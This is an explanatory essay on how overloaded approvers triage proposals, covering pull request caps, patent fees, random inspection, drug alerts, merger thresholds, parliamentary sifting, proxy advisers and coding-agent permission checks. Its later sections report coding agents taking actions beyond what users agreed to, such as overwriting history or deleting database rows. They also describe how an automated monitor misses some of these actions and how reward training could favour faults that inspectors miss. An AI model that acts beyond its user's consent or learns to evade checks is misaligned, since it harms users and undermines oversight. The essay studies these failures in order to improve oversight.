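The decline after May may partly reflect new restrictions. Chiang (2026) reports in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* that by February 2026 GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, had let maintainers turn off pull requests from outsiders, and that in June it let them limit how many a person can have open at once. Chiang also cites a website that had collected the AI policies of 221 large or widely used projects by November. Only 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted AI assistance on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

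The drawing tool tldraw and the AI project Flue have gone further and refuse all outside pull requests, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). Vercel's AI SDK had almost 800 pull requests waiting by late June.

A government that consults the public can't easily limit who comments, since it is supposed to hear from anyone affected. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received, until Weiss withdrew them. Officials don't approve or refuse comments, but generated ones may take up time they need for genuine comments, or give them a false idea of how many people hold a view.

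### Limits on the number of proposals

A cap protects the approver's time without charging anyone money. It can also improve quality, because a researcher with nine ideas and six places has to drop three, and probably knows better than the reviewers which are weakest. In October curl lowered its limit on open pull requests to two per contributor. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* explains that it is better for a contributor to finish each one properly before sending more. This kind of limit lets a good contributor make many proposals over a year, whereas NIH's annual limit stops a seventh application however good it is.

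Caps apply to each name or account, so a determined proposer can get around them where anyone can open a new account, as curl's banned reporters could. NIH's cap is harder to evade because its applicants are identifiable people with employers, although a large laboratory could still spread its applications among several lead researchers.

Approvers usually soften a cap by exempting people they already trust. Since October, GitHub has allowed projects to exempt contributors automatically if their account is old enough or they have had enough changes accepted. This makes it harder to be a newcomer. Lamb, who helps maintain the database software Apache DataFusion, used to give new contributors priority, because the project needed programmers and helping people learn was an investment. After some people sent ten or more pull requests in a day, the project introduced a cap, and Lamb now plans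 to concentrate on people who use the software.

Chiang worries more about GitHub's limits on issues, the messages Chiang considers the main way for people who don't write code to report a problem. Chiang also warns against treating such limits as protection from attack. In the recent xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, the malicious versions came from developer accounts the projects already trusted.

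### Fees and deposits

The US Patent Office charges much less to examine an application than the examination costs. In 2016 it spent about $4,200 on an average application and charged a large company $1,600, according to The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), which summarises a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman. The office made up the difference with fees for issuing and renewing patents, which it collects only if it approves an application. Frakes and Wasserman would raise the examination fee to cover the cost and abolish the fee for issuing a patent. This would discourage weak applications and remove a reason to approve them.

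They would also limit repeat applications to one, because the current rules let applicants refile as often as they like, so the office can never finally reject an application. Suppose an examiner stops a bad application 70% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The application then has a 30% chance of approval with no repeats, 51% with one and 76% with three. Repeats also make refusal more work than approval, since a refused application may come back. Frakes and Wasserman found that when the backlog grew, the office seemed to grant more patents in the fields where applicants refile most.

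Higher fees could deter some good applications, but Frakes and Wasserman argue that, on the available evidence, doubling or tripling the examination fee would not substantially reduce access to patents. Because a $4,200 fee would still be harder for a lone inventor to pay than for a drug company, they would give individuals and small firms a rebate funded by renewal fees. Limiting repeats also has a drawback in fields like biotechnology, where applicants have good reasons to refine their claims as they go, so the proposal allows one repeat.

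Charging is harder for a project like curl. Stenberg has considered an entrance fee for security reports but decided against it for now, because collecting money from many countries and handling complaints would add work, and some people with real findings would not pay.

A fee also selects proposers by how much they expect to gain, which may have little to do with how good their proposals are. A $50 fee won't stop a fraudster who hopes to make $10,000, but it may stop a user who has found a fault and would gain nothing by reporting it. Anderson and de Palma call a case like this "Gresham's law of junk mail". If the messages most profitable to send are the least useful to receive, they crowd out the better ones, and in the extreme case recipients stop reading altogether.

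There is a little experimental evidence on such charges. *Markets for Attention* (2002) reports two laboratory experiments in which senders had to pay postage for email. They sent fewer messages and chose them more carefully, but recipients did not treat higher postage as a sign that a message was important. A fee may therefore reduce the number of proposals without leading approvers to read the remaining ones more closely.

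A deposit that the proposer gets back unless the proposal turns out to be bad seems fairer than a fee. Anderson and de Palma mention a similar scheme for email, in which senders get their money back only if the recipient likes the message. In the original pile, where 5% of proposals are bad, an approver with λ = 2 refuses 8% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. If every refusal forfeits a deposit of $100, a good proposal costs its proposer $8 on average and a bad one $95. At λ = 8 these averages fall to $4 and $14. Above λ ≈ 9.3 the approver reads nothing and everybody gets the deposit back, so bad proposals are free again. A fee would still discourage the least profitable proposals, because it doesn't depend on anybody reading them.

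An approver who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to refuse good proposals. Similarly, Anderson and de Palma find that recipients who set their own price for being contacted charge too much, which turns away messages that would have benefited both sender and recipient.

### Many matters in one proposal

Someone who may make only six proposals, or who pays for each one, has a reason to bundle more into each. Bundling can get a bad proposal past even an approver who reads everything. In the worked example, each good proposal is worth +1 and the bad one is worth −10, so a package of ten good proposals and the bad one is worth zero, and adding an eleventh good proposal raises it to +1. An approver who can only accept or refuse the whole package is then right to accept it, even after finding the bad part. If the proposals were made separately, the approver would accept the eleven good ones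 and refuse the bad one, for a total of +11.

In November 2026, an automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source code for security flaws, reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counted five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and three findings that were not faults. The remaining one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A limit on the number of messages would have counted the email as one submission. But the email included a separate report on each finding, so the maintainers could act on the good ones and reject the bad one, just as council members can pull an item from a consent agenda.

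An approver who sets a cap or a fee therefore also needs the right to split a proposal. Basing the cap or fee on pages or lines of code instead of the number of proposals would remove much of the reason for bundling, but proposers might then leave out the explanations that make a proposal quick to check.

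## Do triage rules catch more bad proposals?

Caps and fees can reduce the number of proposals, but curl's maintainers still received more good reports than they could handle. An approver in that position has to choose what to read, and can use a triage rule to decide in advance which proposals to read closely, read lightly or pass unread.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest rule is a size threshold, such as reading every contract above $1 million. Anyone can apply it without studying the file. A risk score uses more information, such as the proposer's record and the kind of request, to estimate how likely each proposal is to be bad. Under tiered review, some proposals get a closer reading than others. For example, a clerk might check every form for missing answers and pass only the unusual ones to a senior colleague. With random sampling, the approver chooses which proposals to read by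 chance.

Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 50 of them are bad. The approver has time to read 50 and notices any fault in those. Reading 50 at random catches 2.5 bad proposals on average, or 5% of them. Now suppose a risk score puts 30 of the bad proposals in its top 100. Reading half of those 100 at random catches 15 on average, six times as many. The other 35 still pass, 15 because the approver had no time to read them and 20 because their risk scores were too low to reach the top 100.

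A size threshold may catch no more bad proposals than random selection would. If large proposals are bad as often as small ones, the 50 largest contain 2.5 bad ones on average. Reading them probably still prevents more harm, because a fault in a large contract usually costs more, which is the argument for dollar limits on consent agendas.

Tiers can catch more bad proposals than the score alone if a light look reveals enough faults. Suppose a light look takes a fifth as long as a full reading and reveals 60% of faults. In the time needed for 50 full readings, the approver could look lightly at the top 100 proposals and 150 of the others, and would catch 20 bad ones. If a light look revealed less than 45% of faults, the approver would catch more by reading 50 of the top 100 in full. A light look reveals a missing signature but probably not an invented figure.

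These numbers hold only if proposers don't react. Once they learn how the score works, they can split a contract in two or leave out whatever raises the score. If half of the 30 bad proposals in the top 100 drop out of it, reading half of the top 100 catches only 7.5 bad proposals on average.

| How the approver uses the time | Bad proposals caught | Caught after proposers learn the score |
|---|---|---|
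| 50 at random | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 of the top 100 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 40 of the top 100, 10 of the rest at random | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| Light look at the top 100 and 150 of the rest | 20 | 12.5 |

Keeping a score secret helps for a while. But when proposals take almost no effort to make, a proposer can send many variations and see which ones reviewers question.

An approver who starts to catch half as many bad proposals can't tell from that drop alone whether proposers have improved or have learned to get past the score. The ten random readings in the third row help to show which, because they come from the proposals that the score rated safe, but they do so slowly. Over 20 piles of this size, they would include about four bad proposals if nobody had learned the score and about eight if half of the 30 had got past it.

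### How large a penalty must be

Random sampling catches few bad proposals, but a proposer who knows the rule can't use that knowledge to avoid it. It can therefore discourage bad proposals if the approver penalises the proposers it catches. Let p be the chance that the approver inspects a proposal, g the proposer's gain if a bad one passes, and F the penalty if an inspection exposes it. A bad proposal then earns its proposer, on average,

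(1 − p) × g − p × F.

This is zero or less, so that making the proposal no longer pays, when

F ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

An approver who can read 50 proposals inspects 10% of a pile of 500, so the penalty for a bad proposal must be at least 9 times the gain to deter it. In a pile of 50,000, the approver inspects only 0.1%, and the penalty must be at least 999 times the gain. For a bad proposal that would bring in $100, the minimum penalty rises from $900 to $99,900.

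The formula holds only if an inspection always reveals the fault. If inspections reveal it only half the time, inspecting 10% of proposals deters only as much as inspecting 5% perfectly, and the penalty must be 19 times the gain. The formula also leaves out the cost of making the proposal. If a bad proposal costs $20 to make, the required penalty falls from $900 to $700. If AI reduces that cost to $1, the required penalty rises to $890.

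Penalties of 999 times the gain are rarely practical. Many proposers couldn't pay them, and a court might refuse to enforce them. Inspectors also make mistakes, so an honest proposer would occasionally face ruin.

A risk score changes each proposal's chance of inspection. In the example, the approver has a 50% chance of reading a proposal in the top 100, so a penalty equal to the gain is enough to deter a bad one. Outside the top 100 the chance is zero, and no penalty deters anyone. If the approver reserves ten random readings for the other 900 proposals, their chance of being read rises to one in 90, and a penalty of 89 times the gain would deter bad ones. Deterrence is a better reason for random readings than the 0.2 bad proposals they catch.

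### Who pays when the proposer is an AI system?

An AI system has no money to lose, so a fine has to fall on someone else, such as the company that developed the system or whoever uses it to make proposals. A developer can retrain the system, but a user can only give it better instructions, check its work or switch to another product, so a fine on users reaches the developer indirectly, through lost customers. Many faulty proposals from AI systems are unintended errors, but a fine can still reduce these if fixing them costs the developer less than paying the fine.

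Developers could also build the penalty into training by rewarding the system for proposals that pass and penalising it for faults that inspectors find. The condition above would then apply to rewards instead of money. But such training could favour faults that inspectors tend to miss. If it did, the chance of detection would fall and the same penalty would no longer be enough.

Inspection is more effective against AI systems than against people because a single system may make thousands of proposals, and its copies are likely to share the same weaknesses. Suppose a system makes 100 bad proposals and the approver inspects 1% of everything. The chance of finding at least one of the 100 is 63%. If the approver then suspends every proposal from that system, its developer loses far more than it would gain from one bad proposal. If a hundred people each made one bad proposal, each would have only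 a 1% chance of being inspected. The deterrent only works if the approver knows which system made each proposal and can do without that system.

### Ranking warnings about drugs

Hospitals have used tiers for years in their software for ordering medicines. The software compares a new order with the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor of potentially harmful combinations. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. Doctors see so many warnings that they override most of them, much as users of coding agents click through permission prompts.

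*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared how staff responded to software warnings about drug interactions at two hospitals, only one of which displayed the warnings in tiers by severity. Staff accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, according to the summary in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

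The difference is large, but two hospitals can differ in many ways besides their software. A rate of exactly 100% also suggests that staff may not have been free to override those warnings. If so, part of the improvement came from taking the decision away from doctors rather than from helping them notice the warnings.

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) examines a simpler change. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing doctors drug interaction warnings of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. The study compares the five months before and after. The researchers looked at orders that triggered only one warning, so they could tell which warning the doctor was responding to.

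| Type of warning | Warnings before | Accepted | Warnings after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction warnings nearly doubled, but only to 3.9%. This rise may not mean that doctors paid more attention. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate warnings in the earlier period. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of the severe warnings and about 1.5% of the rest, removing the rest would produce the same figures without any change in behaviour. Doctors accepted 175 interaction warnings, down from 398, so they had probably been acting on some of the warnings that the hospital removed.

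Doctors didn't use the attention they saved on other warnings, though the hospital had also hoped they would. They accepted duplicate-drug warnings at the same rate as before and allergy warnings slightly less often. Earlier studies of hospitals that reduced their warnings had inconsistent results, and two found no change in the share that doctors accepted.

Even the top tier of warnings can consist mostly of false alarms. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 warnings that the software classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Half of the warnings were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software looked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored facts about the individual patient, such as heart readings. Pharmacists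 who reviewed a sample of the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

So most of those overrides were probably right. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* similarly found that only one warning in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors who have learned that a "very severe" label seldom matters will treat it like any other, as rational inattention predicts. A new top tier would help them only if the software assigned it more accurately.

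### Mergers below the threshold

Companies can respond to a rule about which mergers the government examines, whereas drug interactions don't change in response to the software. Since 1976, US law has required companies planning a large merger to notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually for up to 30 days, before completing it. In 2001, Congress raised the notification threshold from roughly $10 million to $50 million. This affected only which mergers the authorities would hear about in advance, not which mergers were legal.

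*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses the increase in the merger-reporting threshold to study deterrence. Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the newly exempt deals, while other mergers of the same size did not rise in the same way. Larger deals, which companies still had to report, showed no such pattern. If companies had ignored the threshold, the kinds of mergers they proposed should have stayed the same. The *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) estimates that the change led to about 324 additional mergers between competitors a year.

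This is worse than the gaming in the worked example, where some bad proposals escaped examination but the total stayed at 50. Here the rule also seems to have increased the number of doubtful proposals, because companies went ahead with mergers they would not otherwise have attempted. On average, reported mergers are unlikely to be investigated. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the authorities investigated 169 of 1,637 in 2020, and 8.4% of those just above the threshold. Mergers between close competitors are presumably much more likely to be investigated, and these are the mergers that increased when the risk of investigation disappeared.

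Some companies also seem to manipulate a merger's value to avoid notification, which the law forbids. This is hard to detect in the data because buyers and sellers like round numbers. Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million. But *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, reports an abnormal number of deals that narrowly avoid review. These tend to involve private companies and contract terms that leave some discretion over what the deal is worth.

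The threshold also led companies to disclose less about their mergers. An exempt merger is least likely to be challenged if the authorities never hear of it, and law firms warn clients that an announcement can attract attention. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that the number of mergers with undisclosed values grew by nearly 50% after 2001 relative to those with disclosed values. An approver who skips small proposals may therefore also lose the outside information that would show whether skipping them was a mistake.

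Critics dispute how much harm followed. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) accepts that the change led to more mergers, but points out that Wollmann's data could not show that the additional mergers were anticompetitive. Two small competitors may merge to cut costs, and their customers may benefit. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann later studied dialysis clinics, where harm is easier to measure, and found that exempt mergers almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration and led to more hospital admissions and deaths among patients. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and can't easily travel to a distant clinic, so the effects in most other industries are probably milder.

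A dialysis clinic is a small business by national standards but may be one of only two in a town, so the size of the deal was a poor measure of what was at stake for the people it affected. A threshold based on local market share would work better, but the authorities would have to investigate each market before applying it, which would use up some of the time a threshold is meant to save.

### Laws that pass unless Parliament objects

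British ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, under powers given by Acts of Parliament. Most of these instruments follow the negative procedure, under which they become or remain law unless either House of Parliament votes against them, usually within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament has to vote in favour. The Act that grants the power normally fixes the procedure, so this triage may happen many years before anyone writes the instrument.

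In the 2019–21 session, ministers laid 904 instruments that were already signed into law and subject to the negative procedure. *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) reports that MPs put down motions against 13 of them and the House of Commons debated eight, five of these after the 40-day objection period had ended. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so an MP who reads an instrument and finds a fault can't count on a debate. The Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979. Igor Judge, the former Lord Chief Justice, found that the two Houses had rejected 17 of about 170,000 instruments since 1950, according to Andrew Mitchell's *The dangers of delegated legislation*.

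Brexit risked making this worse, because ministers expected to need 800 to 1,000 instruments to adapt EU law, a forecast they later cut to under 600. Parliament responded in 2018 with a second round of triage, known as sifting. When a minister proposed to use the negative procedure under the main Brexit Act, a committee in each House had ten sitting days to recommend the affirmative procedure instead. The minister could refuse but had to explain why in writing.

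The committees used this power fairly often. UK Parliament's *Statutory instrument should be laid under the affirmative procedure* lists 80 instruments that they moved to this procedure, and UK Parliament's *Statutory instrument can be laid under the negative procedure* lists 269 that they left where the minister had put them. So ministers had to seek a vote on 23% of the instruments they had hoped to pass without one. The 80 included rules on trade in cat and dog fur and on flying flags in Northern Ireland.

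The Lords committee did not become more lenient as its workload grew, at least at first. According to the House of Lords, it recommended upgrading 2 of the 19 instruments it sifted before October 2018, and 40 of the 201 it sifted over the following months. It had recruited 11 more members and split into two groups that met weekly, so its capacity to examine instruments had grown too. By spring 2019 the government had not rejected any recommendation from either House.

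The committees often chose different instruments. UK Parliament's *European Statutory Instruments Committee (ESIC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative procedure* lists 57 instruments chosen by the Commons committee, and its *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative procedure* lists 53 chosen by the Lords committee. If the 80 instruments include every one that either committee chose, both chose only 30. The committees worked together and one recommendation was enough, so they may have differed partly because they divided the work. But the small overlap also suggests that a single committee would have left many instruments under the negative procedure.

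It is less clear what an instrument gained by moving up to the affirmative procedure. The Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, predicted in *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs* that sifting would add little, because the Commons examined instruments poorly under both procedures. Vangimalla and West found that the median Commons debate on an affirmative instrument lasted 20 minutes, and that 37 such debates ended within ten. Each debate needs a room, clerks and more than a dozen MPs. The Hansard Society's Ruth Fox told Casalicchio, for *Instruments of change*, that many MPs see the process as a waste of time.

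Debates on negative instruments, which happen only when somebody wants one, had a median length of 70 minutes. They probably last longer because the instruments are more controversial, so an ordinary affirmative instrument might not get 70 minutes even if MPs could choose to debate it. Still, the comparison supports letting MPs choose what to debate rather than making them debate everything in a category. In the worked example, reading a proposal from the top 100 was certain to reveal its faults. A 20-minute debate among MPs who don't want to be there is much less likely to do so, however well the committees sift.

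Sifting also selects whole instruments rather than individual provisions. One set of Brexit regulations on product safety ran to more than 600 pages, and the Lords committee called its length and complexity an obstacle to scrutiny. Moving an instrument like that up for debate doesn't identify which provisions might be a problem.

The Lords committee has more influence when it explains what it has found. In July 2018 it reported on an instrument that relaxed the controls on police and intelligence agencies using children as undercover informants. Peers raised concerns and newspapers covered the story widely. This was not a Brexit instrument, so the sifting procedure did not apply. The committee's report had an effect because it gave people a specific reason to read the instrument.

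### Asking the user less often

Makers of coding agents face a similar choice about which actions need the user's approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to support the argument that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about some, even though it seems more cautious.

Turan collected 125 actions that an agent might take, many deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A combination of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulated system allowed every action below a chosen score and asked a reviewer about the rest. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. Each request beyond that number reduced the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

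| Requests before fatigue begins | Safest share to ask about | Dangerous actions allowed at that share | Dangerous actions allowed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, asking about everything lets through 47 of the 83 actions that should have needed approval or a block, while asking about 64% lets through 35. The system allows some dangerous actions without asking, but the reviewer is fresher for the others and catches enough extra ones that fewer get through overall.

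The simulation had no human participants. Turan assumed how quickly reviewers tire rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. If reviewers never tired, asking about everything would be safest. The figures of 64% and 72% also depend on the actions and score used in the simulation, so they aren't suitable settings for a real agent. The simulation suggests that asking less often makes it harder to overload a reviewer on purpose.

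The simulation also assumes that every request tires the reviewer equally, even an obviously harmless one, and this assumption matters almost as much. A rationally inattentive reviewer who could see the risk scores would ignore low-risk requests and save attention for high-risk ones, so the additional requests would do little damage. Reducing the number of requests helps most when the reviewer has to deal with each one before work can continue and can't tell in advance which ones matter, conditions that describe most coding agents fairly well.

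Even at the best setting, the reviewer with a capacity of 10 lets through more than half of the dangerous actions. Part of the problem is the risk score. To avoid allowing any dangerous action without asking, the system had to ask about practically every safe one too. It is also unclear what a perfect score would look like. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but real users surely also disagree about whether an agent may install a package without asking.

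So far, there is weak evidence on whether people scrutinize requests better when they see fewer of them. Fatigue is only one possible reason why Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, and seeing fewer requests did not make Yan's participants or the doctors at Bayview more careful with the rest. Turan proposes a study that measures how reviewers' reliability changes with the number of requests. If the study randomly assigned people to see 20, 50 or 200 requests and placed the dangerous command at a random point among them, its measurements could replace the assumed curve.

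## Can a second reader, human or machine, do the checking?

An approver with too many proposals can pay someone else to read them. In the original pile, where 5% of proposals are bad, an approver who reads nothing gains an average of 0.45 per proposal. A reader with an attention cost of λ = 2 would stop 95% of the bad ones and raise the average to about 0.85. The reading takes attention worth 0.20 per proposal, so any fee between 0.20 and 0.40 leaves both people better off. But the approver usually can't see whether the reader has read the proposals.

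### What a hired reader costs

Lindbeck and Weibull calculate how much this problem costs the investor in their model, who hires an agent to study a project and decide whether to fund it. If the project is equally likely to double $100 or lose all of it, and a nat of information costs the investor $50, an investor working alone can expect a profit of $21.70 after the cost of studying the project. The table shows the best contract with each of three agents who gather information more cheaply.

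| Agent's attention cost compared with the investor's | Pay for not investing | Pay after a success | Pay after a loss | Investor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | $14.10 | $29.90 | $0 | $12.20 |
| One tenth | $11.00 | $23.90 | $0 | $25.00 |
| One fiftieth | $3.90 | $8.40 | $0 | $42.40 |

So an agent is worth hiring at a tenth of the investor's cost, but not at a fifth. The agent does all the reading and gets only part of the benefit, so a small share of the profit would lead to careless reading. Larger incentives are expensive, because the investor can make the penalty harsher only by raising the pay for not investing. But an investor with no time to study the project at all would do better hiring even the agent in the first row than guessing.

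The agent gets nothing after a loss because, without a penalty, they would earn the most by approving everything unread. Lindbeck and Weibull add in a later version of the work, *Delegation of Investment Decisions, and Optimal Remuneration of Agents* (2019), that the threat of dismissal may work better than a pay cut, especially if dismissal would damage the agent's career.

An AI checker is easily cheap enough for the model, but several of the model's other assumptions fit it poorly. It earns no salary and doesn't save effort for its own benefit, so bonuses and penalties would matter only to the company that makes it, if to anyone. The investor in the model knows exactly how good the agent is at gathering information, whereas the user of an AI checker has to find out by testing it. The agent can also investigate any question if it puts in the effort, but a checker sees only the information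 its designers give it. The model has a single agent and a single project, so it leaves out the possibility that the proposer and the reader make the same mistake.

### Advice on thousands of votes

Investment funds have used hired readers on a large scale for decades. Shareholders vote on a company's directors, on executive pay and on proposals from other shareholders, usually by proxy (without attending the meeting). Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, describes how funds came to vote on nearly everything. In 1988 the US Labor Department told pension managers that voting was part of their duty to clients, and the SEC adopted a similar position in 2003. Most investment managers then promised to vote all their shares at every meeting. Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees these managers, concedes that SEC guidance may have made buying voting advice look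 like legal protection. A fund that buys advice for this reason has little need to check whether the advice is good.

Two firms dominate the proxy advice business, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Shu, in *The proxy advisory industry*, estimates that in 2021 ISS advised funds with 48% of the assets in this market and Glass Lewis advised funds with 42%. An adviser can study a proposal once and sell the result to many clients, so each client pays far less than it would to do the work itself.

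Funds could vote as advisers recommend because both see the same merits in a proposal. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) separated the effect of advice from that of merit by using a cutoff in ISS's voting guidelines, which gave otherwise similar companies different recommendations. In 2010 and 2011, a negative recommendation reduced support for a company's executive pay by 25 percentage points.

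Shu compared how each adviser's clients and non-clients voted on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis the difference was 13 points. Funds may choose an adviser whose views they already share, but Shu also looked at funds that bought advice from both firms. Those that voted through ISS's software agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those that used Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Both groups had the same advice available, so convenience probably explains part of the difference.

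In a working paper sent to the SEC, Shu (2020) estimated that the share of ISS clients who followed its recommendations blindly rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. Others seem to use the advice to decide which proposals to examine. BlackRock's head of corporate governance once said that the firm looked closely at shareholder proposals only when an adviser had identified an issue. Shu also found that when ISS agreed with a company's management, the company received slightly more votes from ISS clients, and that this effect was larger at funds with more votes to cast. So if an adviser overlooks a problem, its busiest clients are probably the least likely to find it.

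These studies measure how far investors follow advice and can't show how often the advice is right.

### Large investors turn to AI

Politicians and large investors have recently tried to reduce the advisers' influence. In December 2025 a White House executive order directed regulators to reconsider the rules on proxy advice and to examine whether investment managers who followed such advice had breached their duties. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo then dropped the advisers' recommendations, according to *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen, 2026). Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting guidelines in 2027 and base its advice on each client's priorities. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, according to *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*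 (Dina, 2026).

JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced its proxy advisers with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm would rely on the platform alone, but *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. If that description is right, the managers still approve each vote and can follow the software as readily as others followed ISS.

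The advisers' influence seems to have survived so far. *Staying Alive*, by Carter, Carlock and colleagues, compared votes at the annual meetings of S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026. Executive pay plans that ISS opposed received 28 points less support than those it backed, up from a gap of 26 points in 2025. But for shareholder proposals on corporate governance, the gap fell from 35 points to 23.

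These gaps don't measure ISS's influence directly. ISS opposed fewer pay plans in 2026, and if it dropped its objections to borderline plans, the ones it still opposed would have been less popular anyway. It would also be hard to see in these averages that one investor had stopped following ISS. If an investor with 3% of the votes had always followed ISS and then began to vote the same way whatever ISS recommended, the gap would shrink by about three points at most.

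Some evidence suggests that AI can do the advisers' work. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, gave an AI model ISS's guidelines and asked it to judge shareholder proposals. It matched ISS's recommendation 75% of the time and predicted shareholder support better than ISS's recommendations alone. Disagreements were more common at companies that disclosed using a governance consultant. Those companies may have influenced ISS, or companies with unusual or difficult proposals may be more likely to hire consultants.

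*The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) reports that AI models substantially outperformed both advisers at choosing votes that increase a company's value. This measure is closer to a test of quality than agreement with other shareholders is, although some investors also vote for environmental or social reasons.

AI models can have leanings of their own. The consultancy Kekst CNC asked four language models about nearly 50 contests in which activist investors put up their own candidates for a company's board. According to *Proxy Voting* (2026), the models favoured the activists in 45% of cases and the company in 37%, while the advisers ISS and Glass Lewis backed the company in about 55%. Well over half of the models' answers also treated the advisers' recommendations as a deciding factor. An investor who asked one of these models to check ISS's recommendation would therefore get an answer based partly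 on that recommendation.

### Automated checks on coding agents

Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, approves or blocks actions itself instead of advising the user. Anthropic explains that reading files and editing those in the user's project need no check. A model quickly screens most other actions and is set to block doubtful ones. If it flags an action, a slower step reviews it with written reasoning before the block becomes final. In an early test, the second step reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones.

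The final system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

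Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a working company database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Less severe harm was also less common under auto mode.

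These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they also depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose ten sessions in each mode caused serious harm. If the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. This could happen if, for example, blocked attempts led the system to flag sessions that ended harmlessly. Anthropic also used data only from accounts whose owners had agreed to share it.

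Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty. If the grader misreads consent the same way the check does, it will count some of the harm that auto mode allowed as harm the user requested, which would make the 2.4% too low.

Users also chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching to manual review for work on live systems, where a mistake does the most damage. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm however carefully people check. But auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to do harm in a session. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids self-selection because testers and auto mode judged the same commands, and auto mode did better there too. Together the two results make it likely that auto mode is safer than ordinary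 manual approval, but they don't establish by how much.

### When the user gets the decision back

When auto mode blocks an action, the coding agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running where nobody can answer. Some actions, such as sending passwords outside the organisation, remain blocked even if the user asks for them, and the user can carry them out only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

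An agent should seldom reach these limits by accident. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, an agent would have to attempt about 5,000 ordinary actions to get 20 wrongful blocks. Three wrongful blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely unless the check was using a wrong interpretation of the task. Requests that follow repeated blocks are therefore much more likely to be dangerous than ordinary ones, so a user who gets the decision back has good reason to read them closely.

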